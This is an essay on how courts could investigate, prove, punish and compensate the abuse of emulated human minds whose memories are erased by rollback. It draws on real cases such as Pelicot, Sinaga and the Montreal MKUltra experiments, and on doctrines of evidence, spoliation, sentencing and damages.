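In September 2020 a security guard caught Pelicot filming up women's skirts in a supermarket. Leicester, Nouvian and Lesprit (2024), in *I wanted all of society to be a witness*, report that police then found more than 20,000 photos and videos of the abuse on his computer drives, in folders with names such as "abuse" and "her rapists". Police had released him while they examined his equipment, and that October he drugged his wife so that another man could rape her. They arrested him again in November. When officers showed Gisèle Pelicot a photograph of herself,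 she did not recognise the woman in it. A host left free during an investigation could also go on abusing the worker, and could delete the evidence, so investigators would have to take control of its machines as soon as they suspected a crime.

The files established what had happened, but police still had to identify the men. The Star's *French husband kept meticulous records of wife's alleged rapists, court told* (2024) describes how a team of four worked to identify them. Pelicot had given each man a subfolder, often under a nickname. The team compared the recordings with his phone bills, asked Microsoft to help trace 11 Skype contacts, and used facial recognition, which identified about a third of the men. Matching the phone numbers to names took nearly two years. The team counted 72 men in the footage. Of the suspects they identified, they dropped two for lack of evidence.

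Many defendants said they had thought they were joining a couple's sex game in which the wife pretended to be asleep, and some said her husband's consent was enough. The prosecution used the footage to answer them. According to the NZ Herald, the lead investigator told the court that Gisèle Pelicot did not appear conscious in any video and snored loudly through most of the rapes. One man at first claimed that somebody had doctored the videos, but The Nightly's *Dominique Pelicot* reports that police found evidence on his phone that he was lying. In December 2024 five judges convicted all 51 defendants, one of them for drugging and raping his own wife with Dominique Pelicot's help. Dominique Pelicot received 20 years, the maximum, and the others received between three and 15.

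CBS News' *French appeals court revisits Gisèle Pelicot rape case* (2025) reports that 17 of the men filed appeals but only one, Husamettin Dogan, pursued his. He said that Dominique Pelicot had deceived him and that he had spent only half an hour at the house. Investigators had 107 photos and 14 videos from that night, and the times showed that he stayed at least three hours and 24 minutes, according to The Citizen's *Man who raped Gisele Pelicot knew she was unconscious, French court hears*. The footage was also evidence that he knew she was unconscious. The two men whispered, and once, when Gisèle Pelicot moved slightly, Dogan drew back and waited before continuing. He said he had felt under pressure, but the investigator found no threat or force in the videos.

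Dominique Pelicot testified that he had told Dogan beforehand that his wife was drugged and that he would film the visit (Courthouse News, *I was looking for someone to abuse my wife*, 2025). Gisèle Pelicot could not describe the night, but she could tell the court that she had never consented (Hallam, *Pelicot rape case appellant sentenced to 10 years in jail*, 2025). A restored worker could give the same kind of evidence, because it remembers everything it agreed to before 09:00. Three judges and a panel of citizens raised Dogan's sentence from nine years to ten (Joubioux and Blackburn, *French court increases sentence to 10 years*, 2025).

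About twenty of the men are probably still free, because police have their faces but not their names. Identifying people who abuse emulations would be harder, because an abuser in a simulated room can wear any face. Even a perfect recording of what the worker saw might not identify anyone, so investigators would have to find out whose account or key controlled the figure.

### Phones, notebooks and partial memories

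Reynhard Sinaga, a student in Manchester, drugged men he met near nightclubs and filmed himself raping them. The Journal (2020) reports that the victims had little or no memory of the hours that followed. Greater Manchester Police had never heard of him until June 2017, when one man woke up and fought him off. The man gave police one of Sinaga's phones, according to the Inquirer's *UK's 'most prolific rapist' Reynhard Sinaga shocks, shames Indonesians at home, abroad*.

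Investigators found 3.29 terabytes of film. The judge praised the police and lawyers who had to view hundreds of hours of it, the Law Gazette reports. According to DW, Sinaga claimed that the men had been playing dead, but prosecutors pointed out that some were snoring. Over four trials, juries convicted him of 159 offences against 48 men. The judge imposed a life sentence with a minimum of 30 years, which the Court of Appeal later raised to 40. Many victims did not know for certain what had happened until the police visited them. When the judge passed sentence, police had linked him to more than 190 possible victims and had yet to identify about 70 of them.

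The French surgeon Joël Le Scouarnec kept diaries of his abuse of patients over 25 years. Most of the victims were children, and many were under anaesthesia or just waking from it. The BBC's *French paedophile surgeon who abused hundreds sentenced to 20 years in jail* reports that police used the diaries to trace his victims, many of whom had no memory of the abuse. A diary might record fantasies, so it helps to have evidence that the writer did not control, such as medical records. BreakingNews.ie reports that some victims learned only from their medical records that they had been in hospital at the time.

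Le Scouarnec admitted abusing all 299 victims in the case, and in May 2025 the court sentenced him to 20 years. In August 2026 a court in Lorient opened a new inquiry into 10 alleged rapes and 40 alleged sexual assaults on children, according to RTL's *Le Scouarnec* (2026).

In June 2026 a 59-year-old German woman accused her former husband of drugging, abusing and filming her for 16 years. franceinfo's *16 ans de viols filmés* (2026) reports that police found dozens of videos at his home and that she says she knew nothing about them. This is an accusation, not a conviction, but the evidence is of the same kind.

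The Toronto case is the exception because the drugs did not completely block the victims' memories. George Doodnaught, an anaesthetist, assaulted 21 women during surgery while a surgical drape hid him from his colleagues. Ontario's medical regulator, the CPSO, records that he had put all of them under conscious sedation. Law360 Canada's *EVIDENCE* (2017), a summary of his appeal, says that several women came forward while investigators were looking into a single complaint. Most of the 21 testified, and ABC7 Chicago's *Canadian doctor convicted of sexually assaulting 21 sedated woman during surgeries* reports that their accounts were generally similar.

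The defence argued that the sedatives had given the women vivid sexual dreams. The judge rejected this and, according to NDTV, found that Doodnaught had relied on "the amnesiac effects of the drugs to shield him from complaints". CFJC Today's *Anesthetist who sexually assaulted sedated patients loses appeal* (2017) reports that the trial lasted 76 days and that the appeal court upheld the conviction. He received a ten-year sentence. Prosecutors could not build a case like this from the memories of rolled-back emulations, because a rollback leaves no partial memories to compare.

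In the other three convictions, the main evidence was a record that the offender had made for his own pleasure. Cases like these probably make police look more effective than they are, since an offender who drugged people and kept no record would be much less likely to appear in court. A host that abused emulated minds and had read about these cases would not keep such a record.

Evidence used to convict an offender can also hurt the victim again. In November 2026, Gisèle Pelicot accused a French publisher of sharing intimate images of her with journalists, according to Euronews' *Gisèle Pelicot accuses French publisher of sharing intimate photos* (2026). RTL's *Je suis profondément choquée* (2026) reports that the images came from the court file and that the publisher allegedly sent them out to promote a psychoanalyst's book. Leaking a snapshot of an emulated victim would be far worse, because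 someone could run it.

### What would replace the offender's own records

For an emulation, the evidence would have to come from the log, surviving snapshots, other copies or insiders. In American courts, a party offering an item as evidence must first produce enough proof for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Since 2017, a qualified person's certificate has been enough to authenticate a file copied from a computer, typically by attesting that the copy's hash matches the original's. The other side can still dispute what the file means.

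The log would be the easiest evidence to authenticate. A representative of the outside body would produce the receipts it had issued, and an expert would recompute the log's hashes and compare them with the receipts. A match would rule out later changes to the log, but not mistakes in what the software recorded.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In the Post Office scandal, that presumption helped prosecutors convict more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many because a faulty accounting system called Horizon had shown money missing. Parliament quashed hundreds of those convictions in 2024. A host accused of running a secret ten-hour session should therefore be able to examine the logging software and its history of faults. The prosecution should also have to corroborate the log with independent evidence, such as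 computing meter readings.

A snapshot alone can show that the worker was abused without showing who did it. If the registry holds state B, the worker's state at 09:06, and its hash matches the one in the log, then it is the state the host recorded when it stopped the run. But if an employee finds a snapshot on one of the host's old disks and no log mentions it, its origin is uncertain. An expert might confirm that the mind is the worker's and that it remembers ten hours of abuse, but somebody else could have stolen the 09:00 snapshot, abused a copy on another machine and left the result there. The prosecutor would have to prove where the run took place, perhaps from backup records or from computing that the host used that day and cannot explain.

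Other emulations could testify about what they saw. A copy made halfway through the run could describe the first five hours. But ten copies made from one snapshot would give the same account because they share one memory, so a jury should count them as one witness. The Toronto patients, by contrast, were separate people, so dreaming was a poor explanation for their 21 similar accounts.

Insiders are the most familiar kind of witness, and courts know their weaknesses. An engineer may hope for a reward, or for leniency if she restored the snapshot herself. Dominique Pelicot was the worst offender in his own case, and his evidence against Dogan was believable mainly because the footage matched it. An engineer's account would be much stronger if she named a time and the log then showed a rollback at that time.

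### Replaying the run

If the registry has the 09:00 snapshot and a record of the worker's inputs during the six minutes, an expert could replay the run and compute the hash of the final state. If the hash equals B, those inputs led from one state to the other, since nobody knows how to construct a different set of inputs that would produce the same hash. The host could then hardly deny what was done to the worker, though it could still dispute who did it.

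The replay might also make somebody suffer for another ten hours, and a court would have to rule before philosophers agree on whether an exact repeat counts as further suffering. In most cases, though, nobody would need to run the mind again. The inputs are roughly a film of what the worker saw and heard, which a jury could watch as the judges in Avignon watched Pelicot's videos. If the host had to log a hash of the inputs as they went in, the court could check that nobody had altered the film. A replay would add only proof of how the worker reacted, and much of that would be on the film too, because the worker would have heard its own voice.

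A replay would be tempting if nobody had logged the hash of the inputs and the defence said they were forged. If a snapshot from partway through had survived, the expert could replay just a short stretch. Ten minutes of replay from a snapshot taken in the tenth hour, for example, might be enough to show that the record for those minutes was genuine. If a defence lawyer doubted that replay worked at all, the expert could also test the software on a harmless hour of the worker's ordinary day.

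A defendant might insist on a full replay, since defendants usually have a right to test the evidence against them. That right has never included hurting the victim again, so a court should refuse. If a judge did allow a replay of severe suffering, it should happen only once, with both sides' experts present, and they should save the results so that an appeal court never needs another.

### Whether a record can be an experience

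Saving the results raises a further difficulty, because a detailed enough record of a mind might be hard to tell from the mind itself. An online puzzle about emulation makes the point with five cases:

1. Somebody kidnaps a man, tortures him, and then restores his body and mind to exactly their earlier state.
2. Somebody scans his brain and runs an emulation of it being tortured for ten seconds, again and again.
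3. Somebody saves every step of that emulation to disk, then loads the steps into memory one after another without calculating anything.
4. Somebody does the same with encrypted steps, after losing the key.
5. Somebody does the same again, but with a perfect cipher whose key was random and as long as the data, so that the loaded data is indistinguishable from noise.

Almost everyone would call the first case wrong and the last one harmless, since the last amounts to writing random numbers into memory. But each case seems to differ from the one before it only in a technical detail, so it is hard to say at what point they stop being wrong.

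The most natural place to draw the line is between running an emulation and playing back a recording. When a computer runs an emulation, each state of the brain produces the next. When it plays back a recording, it loads each state separately from disk, and it could load them backwards or skip half of them without affecting the rest. If experience depends on one state causing the next, the suffering happened when a computer first calculated the states, and playing them back adds none.

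Not everyone accepts this distinction between computation and playback, because both pass through exactly the same states. The computation, unlike the playback, would have responded to different inputs. But it never received any, so if this difference matters, feeling seems to depend on parts of the machine that never did anything. Some people conclude that playback counts as experience too. Others conclude that something is wrong with the idea that computation produces experience, which would also undermine the case for protecting emulations. Some cases in between are also hard to classify, such as a machine that looks up each neuron's behaviour in a table and calculates only how the neurons affect one another.

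Courts will seldom see the third case in full, because the recording would be enormous. Storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 120 trillion connections, a thousand times a second, takes 120,000 terabytes for each second recorded. At $20 a terabyte, the disks would cost $2.4 million for one second and about $86 billion for the worker's ten hours. But an investigator might well want a few seconds, or a coarser recording of certain regions.

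A sensible rule would let experts read and analyse stored states freely, because almost every theory treats that as harmless, but would require a court order to calculate a new state of a whole mind. The rule should also cover machines that mix playback with calculation, so that an expert can't carry out a replay and call it a playback.

### Waking the abused branch

If state B survives, somebody could restart the abused branch on a safe machine, and it could describe the abuse and answer the court's questions. Human witnesses forget details while they wait for a trial, but the branch would not, because no time would have passed for it, even if police found the snapshot twenty years later.

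The branch would wake in the state in which the host stopped it, possibly still terrified, and would have to hear that years had passed and that another worker had been living its life. It would need somebody it trusted, in a calm place, long before any lawyer spoke to it. A stopped mind cannot agree to being woken. If the law required an interview before each rollback, that would be the time to ask whether the branch would want to wake and testify. If nobody asked, the keyholders would have to decide. The restored worker could advise them, since it has the same character, but it has not been through the same experience.

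The court could not switch the witness off after it testified, because stopping the branch for good would do to it again what the host did at 09:06. A judge who orders a revival is therefore bringing back a second person permanently, and should settle beforehand who will pay to run that person.

Reviving the branch would also be fair to the defendant, who could cross-examine the only other person present. The branch might even clear the host by explaining that the scene was a rescue drill, which the branch had agreed to and could have left. But the law must prevent either side from rehearsing with copies of the witness. A defence team could question a copy, restore it, try different questions, and arrive in court knowing which one would make the witness contradict itself. Prosecutors could coach the witness in the same way. Each side should meet the witness only in sessions logged by an outside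 body, and only the court should be able to start a copy.

Suppose instead that the branch gave an interview before the rollback and that the host then destroyed state B. Criminal courts are reluctant to accept a statement from a witness whom nobody can cross-examine. American courts make an exception if the defendant made the witness unavailable in order to stop the testimony, and in 2008 the Supreme Court required proof of that purpose. A host would reply that it deletes every old branch. A statute for emulations could drop the purpose requirement, so that a host that ends a branch without sealing its final state could not object that the branch is unavailable for cross-examination. The exception should apply only to people who took part in the deletion, so an accused employee who had no say in it would keep the right to object.

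### Questioning an earlier copy of the accused

Proving an abuser's actions is often easier than proving their intent. In Dogan's case, the whispering was good evidence of intent. A host that turned back the worker's clock and held its messages would have left similar evidence, because people rarely do this for maintenance.

If the accused is also an emulation, Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that a court could question a copy of them archived near the time of the act. For example, if an emulated manager says that the 09:00 run was a stress test, the court could start a snapshot of the manager from 08:59, if one exists, and ask what it was about to do. At that point the manager would have had nothing to hide. This would be most useful to an innocent manager, whose earlier self might say that it was about to run a stress test without knowing why anybody was asking. It would be weaker evidence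 of guilt, since the manager could have changed their mind before the run.

The main legal objection to using an archived snapshot of a suspect is the privilege against self-incrimination, which lets suspects refuse to give evidence against themselves. The US Supreme Court has held that the privilege does not cover the contents of papers a suspect wrote voluntarily, and Le Scouarnec's diaries show how damaging such papers can be. A prosecutor might argue that a snapshot is a very detailed diary. That comparison would be fair if experts could read intentions from the stored data, but nobody knows how to do that. Once somebody runs the snapshot and questions it, it gives new answers, which a diary cannot do.

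Whether the copy can refuse to answer depends partly on whether it is the same person as the accused. If it is, the privilege against self-incrimination should cover it. Otherwise it is an ordinary witness and could refuse only to avoid incriminating itself, for example by admitting to a plan. It would then be testifying against someone who shares its whole life up to 08:59. Many legal systems excuse spouses from testifying against each other, and the reasons seem to apply at least as strongly here.

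For the privilege against self-incrimination, a court should treat the copy as the accused, whichever theory of identity is right. Otherwise, police could restart the 08:59 copy until one run produced a confession, which would be very weak evidence. The accused could still choose to offer a copy. The law should forbid jurors from drawing conclusions from a refusal, because otherwise even innocent defendants would feel forced to hand over their minds. None of this would protect a company on trial, because American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

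### Memories that somebody planted

Any testimony from an emulation can be challenged because somebody may have changed its memory. A guilty host could plant a memory of six uneventful minutes, or of agreeing to a drill, and the worker would sincerely defend it. A rival or an angry employee could also give an innocent host's worker a vivid memory of abuse.

Humans are vulnerable to false memories even without any technology. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults a false story about getting lost in a shopping mall as children, and about a quarter of them came to remember it, fully or in part. The defence in Toronto relied on the same weakness when it blamed the sedatives.

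Planting a memory by editing the brain would, like any other edit, show up in a complete log as a mismatch between hashes. Without a log, experts could compare the worker with an older snapshot and look for changes that ordinary learning does not cause, but nobody yet knows what such changes would look like, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree.

Staging the abuse is an easier way to deceive a witness. An employee with a grudge could run the worker through a scene in which a simulated figure with the manager's face and voice abuses it. The worker would have a genuine memory of the abuse and would honestly accuse the wrong person. No examination of its brain could reveal the mistake. This is a strong reason never to convict an individual on an emulation's identification alone. The prosecutor should also have to prove, from login records, signing keys or messages, who was controlling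 the figure.

Courts should be cautious about a worker who testifies for the host. An unharmed worker and an abused worker whose memory was erased would both say "I remember nothing unusual", so the statement is almost worthless as evidence for either side. A judge would have to explain this to the jury, because jurors naturally give weight to a supposed victim's denial that anything happened.

### What a court may infer from a missing record

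Often the host will have deleted everything, and the prosecutor will be able to show only that records are missing. Lawyers call it spoliation when someone destroys or loses evidence they had a duty to keep, and civil courts have long held it against that person. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury that, unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume it had held the finest stones that would fit.

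Modern American civil courts are more careful about electronic data. A judge may tell jurors to presume that lost data was unfavourable to a party only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was merely careless, the judge may do only what is needed to repair the damage to the other side's case. A host that routinely deleted old branches could therefore escape the presumption if a worker sued it.

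Laws on police body cameras come closer to what emulations would need, because they start from a duty to record. Under a 2020 Colorado law, if an officer fails to switch on a camera when required, or tampers with the footage, a court or investigator may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. Under New Jersey's law, if officers break the recording rules, the court presumes that the missing footage would have helped a defendant who reasonably claims this, though the prosecution can rebut the presumption.

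Colorado's inference does not apply in a criminal trial of the officer. The legislature was willing to let officers lose lawsuits over missing footage, but not go to prison over it, because a criminal defendant is presumed innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise.

Some arithmetic shows why the exception makes sense. Suppose that hosts carry out ten million rollbacks and that one in 10,000 hides abuse. Abusive hosts fail to record nine in ten of these 1,000 rollbacks, while honest hosts lose the record of one in 1,000 of theirs through faults and mistakes. Abusive rollbacks would then account for 900 missing records, and honest ones for about 10,000. Only about 8% of missing records would involve abuse, so a jury that convicted on a missing record alone would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

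Other evidence changes the figures quickly. If the meter also shows ten unexplained hours, and only one in 100 of the innocent cases has that feature, about 100 innocent cases remain beside the 900 guilty ones. The chance of guilt is now 90%, which is still too low for a criminal conviction. If the worker's clock was also turned back, which happens in half of the guilty cases and one in 100 of the remaining innocent ones, 450 guilty cases and one innocent case remain. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the innocent explanations are unrelated. A single faulty system might lose the record, misread the meter and reset the clock, so the defence would look for such a fault.

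American constitutional law draws a similar line. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a defendant's intent. In another case that year, about handguns in a car, it allowed jurors to infer a fact if it more likely than not follows from a proven one and they remain free to reject the inference. On the invented figures, a missing record would fail that test by itself but pass it together with the meter reading. English law similarly lets jurors hold a defendant's silence at trial against them but does not let jurors convict on silence alone.

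In a trial for abusing an emulation, jurors should be free to treat a missing record as evidence of abuse if the prosecutor proves that the host had a duty to keep it and knowingly failed to. They should never convict of abuse on the missing record alone. A prosecutor with no other evidence could still charge the host with running an emulation without keeping the required record.

The same fairness should apply when the government loses the evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have identified a child's attacker, and the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the defendant's rights unless they had acted in bad faith. In 2000, a newer DNA test on the evidence cleared Youngblood. If a registry lost the snapshot of state B, it might have destroyed the only witness who could say that the scene was a drill. The court should tell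 jurors that they may assume the lost snapshot would have helped the defence, as New Jersey does with missing police footage.

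## Punishment and redress

Suppose investigators have proved the abuse in the 09:00 example, and the log shows that the host restored the same snapshot 50 times. The worker lived through 50 ten-hour runs, 500 hours in all, and remembers none of them. A criminal court has to decide how many crimes the host committed, and a civil court may have to decide what the host owes a worker who feels perfectly well.

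### One crime or fifty

Suppose the law allows up to ten years in prison for abusing an emulation, and the judge thinks the manager who ordered the runs deserves five years for each run. The sentence then depends heavily on how the court counts the offenses.

| How the court counts | Convictions | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One victim, one continuing crime | 1 | At most 10 years |
| One victim, 50 crimes | 50 | 5 years if the terms run together, 250 if they run one after another |
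| 50 victims, 50 crimes | 50 | The same, plus any charges for ending 50 branches |

Suppose a manager abuses an emulated mind in 50 separate runs, erasing its memory after each one. Treating all the runs as one crime would give the manager little reason to stop after the second, but adding up 50 full terms would produce a sentence longer than a human life.

Most legal systems fall between adding up a full sentence for every offence and punishing many offences as if they were one. French courts do not add up prison terms for crimes they try together, so Dominique Pelicot faced the same 20-year maximum for nine years of rapes as he would have for a single rape. English judges may order terms to run one after another, but must keep the total in proportion to the offending as a whole. The advisory guidelines for American federal courts use a sliding scale. Six equally serious attacks on separate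 occasions can turn a range of about eight to ten years into one of 14 to 17½ years. A fiftieth attack would not raise the range further, though the judge may go above it.

Counting each run as a separate victim is more dangerous than counting it as a separate crime. On some views of identity, each run produced a separate person, so a prosecutor could charge the manager with 50 murders, each carrying a life sentence in England. But the same reasoning would make an honest host a mass murderer for rolling back a consenting worker 500 times a year. A legislature should rule out murder charges for short runs and reserve the gravest charges for ending a branch that has lived long enough to become a very different person.

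Counting runs is also flawed because the host decides where one run ends and the next begins. It could abuse the worker for 500 hours without a break and claim to have committed one crime, or write a script that repeats the run 50 times and claim to have made only one decision. The fairest rule is probably to treat every run as a separate crime, however the host started it, and to base the sentence mainly on the total hours of abuse the victim experienced. Each further hour would add somewhat less to the sentence than the one before.

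If someone abused an emulated mind in fifty separate runs, prosecutors would normally have to prove each crime separately, but the registry might hold a snapshot from only one run. English prosecutors can already put several similar incidents into one charge if together they form a course of conduct. That would suit a case in which the abuse in one run is certain and the log shows 49 other runs just like it.

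### What penalty would deter a host

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a potential offender weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Say that one run of abuse is worth 1,000 to the host, in any currency, and that investigators detect 2% of such runs. The penalty must then exceed:

1,000 ÷ 0.02 = 50,000

If investigators detect half of all missing records, the penalty for a missing record only has to exceed:

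1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2,000

The two penalties also support each other. If the penalty for abuse is only 20,000, a host that hides a run expects to lose 400 for the abuse, so any record penalty above 1,200 makes up the difference. If the host instead logs the run honestly and inspectors detect abuse in 30% of logged runs, it expects to lose 6,000.

A single penalty for all 50 runs would weaken deterrence. The host gains 50,000 from the runs, and if each carries a separate 2% risk of detection, investigators have a 64% chance of detecting at least one (1 − 0.98^50). A flat penalty of 50,000 would then cost the host about 32,000 on average, leaving it about 18,000 ahead, whereas it would only break even if it abused the worker once. The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of runs.

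Honest hosts would sometimes pay too. A host that makes 500 rollbacks a year and loses one record in 1,000 through faults will lose one about every two years. If investigators find half of these losses, the host will pay 2,000 about every four years without having hurt anybody, unless the law excuses hosts that took reasonable care.

The calculation depends on a detection rate that nobody knows, because nobody can count the abuse that investigators miss. A company with assets of 10,000 also has no more to fear from a penalty of 50,000 than from one of 10,000, and the company may pay the fine while the manager who ordered the runs keeps the bonus. Criminologists generally find that a better chance of detection deters people more than a harsher penalty does. If inspectors could raise the rate from 2% to 20%, the penalty for abuse could fall from 50,000 to 5,000.

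The largest gap is abuse committed out of cruelty, which a fine is unlikely to stop. Somebody who abuses a copy for pleasure may value the experience at far more than 1,000, or may not calculate at all. The men who raped Gisèle Pelicot made no money from it, and many had jobs and families to lose. Prison at least keeps such people away from victims, and refusing them the keys to any snapshot would make the abuse hard to commit.

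Punishment has purposes besides deterrence. If a host tortured an emulated mind for ten hours and was fined 2,000 only for the missing record, the torture itself would go unpunished. Prosecutors should still charge the abuse whenever they can prove it.

### Sanctions on the host itself

Most hosts would fear losing their licence more than a fine. If an outside body releases snapshot keys only to approved machines, it can enforce the revocation by refusing to release more keys. Similarly, the Animal Welfare Act lets a court take pets or livestock from a convicted owner and ban that person from keeping others.

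Closing a host would endanger the emulations it had abused, because they would have no computers to run on. A paused emulation doesn't suffer, but it may never run again. In some American states, a court can appoint a temporary manager to take control of a failing nursing home from its owner while the residents stay in place. A court could do the same with a host's data centre. To pay for this, the law could require each host to deposit money when it gets its licence, as many countries require of landfill operators.

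The court would also have to recover every snapshot and the original brain scan, since a banned host with one unencrypted copy could start again in secret, although nobody can prove that no copy remains. The ban should also apply to the people who ran the company, who could otherwise open another one. English courts can already bar someone from being a company director for up to 15 years.

Taking away a licence before a final verdict is risky. Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and tens of thousands of people had lost their jobs by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Appointing a temporary manager is a better first step than closure, because the court can reverse the appointment.

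If the abuser is itself an emulation, the law must specify how to measure a prison sentence. The time limit for prosecution should follow the calendar, but a sentence should count only the time the offender experiences, because otherwise an employer could keep the offender switched off until the sentence ended. If the offender was a manager, the employer might also run a copy saved before the crime and carry on as usual while the guilty copy serves the sentence. Imprisoning the earlier copy would be unjust because it did not commit the crime, but a court could reasonably forbid it to manage anybody.

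### Damages for pain that the plaintiff has forgotten

In 1978 Emma McDougald, then 31, suffered severe brain damage from lack of oxygen during a Caesarean section in New York. She was left in a permanent coma, though her lawyers argued that she responded to some stimuli. A jury awarded her $1 million for conscious pain and suffering and $3.5 million for losing the pleasures of life. The trial judge cut these to a single award of $2 million. In 1989 New York's highest court held in *McDougald v Garber*, in a majority opinion by Wachtler, that she could recover nothing under either heading without "some level of awareness", and ordered a new trial on that part of the damages.

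In *McDougald v. Garber*, Wachtler reasoned that money cannot undo such an injury and can only console the victim, so it does nothing for someone who cannot know about it. Awarding it anyway would punish the defendant, which civil courts may do only when the conduct was worse than negligent. He admitted that, paradoxically, a doctor who did more damage to a brain might pay less. Titone, dissenting, regarded lost enjoyment of life as an objective loss that a plaintiff suffers whether or not she knows about it. English courts are closer to Titone's view. Since the 1960s they have awarded unconscious plaintiffs nothing for pain but substantial sums for the life they can no longer lead.

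American courts enforce the awareness requirement for pain damages. New York Appellate Digest's *The Jury Was Instructed on the Criteria for Conscious Pain and Suffering* reports that an appeal court threw out a $2.5 million award for a nursing-home patient's pain because the judge had not first determined that the patient had some awareness.

None of these rules requires the plaintiff to remember the pain. The 09:00 worker was fully aware for ten hours, so it would pass Wachtler's test if it could prove what happened.

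The host could still argue that the rollback has already done what Wachtler says damages should do, which is to put the victim, as far as possible, in the position they would have been in without the wrong. But a patient whose broken leg has healed perfectly is also back where she started, and courts still compensate her for the months of pain. Unlike Emma McDougald, the worker can also spend the money.

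If the law treated the mind that suffered as a separate person who ended at 09:06, the claim would belong to that person's estate. Most American states let an estate seek damages for pain the person felt before dying, and the restored worker would be the natural heir.

Because the abuse was deliberate, an American court could add punitive damages, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that these should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a jury valued forgotten pain at almost nothing, the punitive damages would therefore be limited too, and the host that erased memories most thoroughly would pay the least. A fixed sum for each hour of suffering would avoid this. At 100 an hour, the 50 runs would bring 50,000 in compensation and up to 450,000 in punitive damages. If the registry still held the final state of any abused branch, some of the money should go towards waking and supporting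 that branch.

### The Montreal experiments

In one real case, the victims' memories were erased and the authorities lost much of the paperwork. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to break down and rebuild the minds of patients at the Allan Memorial Institute in Montreal, many of whom had come to him with depression or anxiety. *Huard v. Attorney General of Canada* (Martineau, 2007) describes how he kept patients asleep with drugs for days and gave them electric shocks that were stronger and more frequent than usual. In the most advanced stage of this process, which he called depatterning, patients might be unable to feed themselves or remember that they were married. He then played them recorded messages for up to 16 hours a day, first about their failings and later encouraging ones, sometimes giving them a paralysing drug to keep them receptive.

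The shocks erased large parts of many patients' memories. In a 1986 opinion for the Canadian government, the lawyer George Cooper found that the treatment was an unjustifiable assault on the brain even by the standards of its time. He also found that the government, which had funded some of the research, was not responsible.

Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that the CIA also funded Cameron, granting him $60,000 in the late 1950s through a front organisation. The money came from MKUltra, the agency's secret research programme on controlling behaviour. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the CIA's director, Richard Helms, and the programme's chief, Sidney Gottlieb, destroyed most of the original records in 1973. An internal CIA record quotes someone as saying this happened over their "stated objections".

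Seven boxes of MKUltra files survived by luck. Turner (1977), in *Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner Director of Central Intelligence*, told the Senate that a budget office had sent them to a records centre in 1970, against normal practice, so the people destroying the files in 1973 missed them. An employee found them while answering freedom of information requests. The papers were mostly financial and named 185 outside researchers and assistants, but none of the people whom the programme had drugged without their knowledge. Some of the missing evidence had never existed, since staff kept no records of how they planned and approved tests, according to a 1963 inspection. According to IBTimes UK's *What Was MK-Ultra*, a CIA officer's Senate testimony in May 2026 has challenged the agency's position that the other files are gone.

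The boxes survived because an office that had no part in the experiments had its own copy of the accounts. A host's computing bills could be useful in the same way if someone other than the host keeps them.

Redress for Cameron's patients was slow and partial. Nine of them sued the United States. *Orlikow v. U.S.* (Penn, 1988) notes that the government described what the patients called an experiment as psychiatric treatment. The government settled in October 1988 for $750,000. One of the nine, Janine Huard, received $66,562.50. She had learned that her treatment was experimental only in 1980, from a newspaper.

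In 1992 Canada offered $100,000 to each former patient who had received "full or substantial depatterning", which the government's order defined as prolonged sleep followed by massive electroshock that reduced the patient's mind to a childlike state. Applicants had to be alive when the money was paid and had to give up any claim against the government or the hospital.

Huard applied and was refused, partly because her records did not show that she had been reduced to a childlike state. Martineau found that the hospital had sent nearly 300 pages, more than nine-tenths of them about the years after 1965. The file held no daily notes from her 45-day stay in 1958, though a doctor's later letter listed some of her treatment, and somebody had edited or altered the progress notes from later years. The official in charge counted 11 shocks, but Martineau found at least 17. He allowed her to challenge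 the refusal even though 12 years had passed since the last decision. A scheme that makes victims prove their treatment from the abuser's records rewards the abuser for losing them. For emulations, the burden of proof should shift to the host once a claimant shows that the host ran them and that records are missing. The scheme should also cover victims that no longer exist, since a host could otherwise avoid paying compensation for a copy by deleting it.

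Families are still in court, and in July 2025 a Quebec judge authorised their class action against the hospital, McGill University and the Canadian government. Éducaloi's *A Class Action for Victims of the MKULTRA Program* notes that authorisation does not determine fault. iNFOnews' *MK-ULTRA mind control class action authorized by Quebec Superior Court* reports that up to 300 families may be eligible. The plaintiffs cannot claim punitive damages under Quebec's human rights charter because the events predate it. Their lawyer expects a long search for evidence, since Cameron died in 1967 and many documents have been destroyed, some deliberately.

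In November 2025, Marcotte refused to let the hospital appeal (*Judgment Rejecting Permission to Appeal*, 2025). Two earlier suits by individual patients had failed, but she accepted that this one was different because it alleges a systematic experiment rather than one doctor's malpractice. Each member will still have to prove that they were a victim. The case was still awaiting trial in 2026.

Two weeks before Marcotte's ruling, Brossard dismissed a separate suit by 51 relatives because Quebec law gave them three years to sue from the time they knew the essential facts (*Judgment Dismissing Steel Action*, 2025). Alison Steel, who brought the suit, had read her mother's medical file by April 2015 but did not sue until February 2019. She had believed that earlier court decisions left her no claim, but a mistake about the law does not extend the deadline. Anyone who tells an emulation about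 erased abuse should therefore also explain, in writing, what it can claim and by when.

### Whether to tell the victim

The restored worker in the 09:00 example is healthy and content, and news of the 50 runs could only upset it, so a kind official might be tempted to say nothing.

The experiences of human victims give some support to both sides. Gisèle Pelicot described the day the police told her as the collapse of her world, but she also told the court that they had saved her life. The news explained her memory lapses, let her get medical treatment and freed her from a husband who was still drugging her. Such news was much harder on some other victims. A former patient of the surgeon Joël Le Scouarnec died in 2021, and the patient's grandparents say that his life fell apart after police told him what was in the surgeon's diaries. In Detroit, the psychologist Rebecca Campbell and her colleagues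 tested a careful way of contacting rape victims whose evidence the police had left untested for years. Most did not react with great distress, but they already knew about the crime, so the comparison is imperfect.

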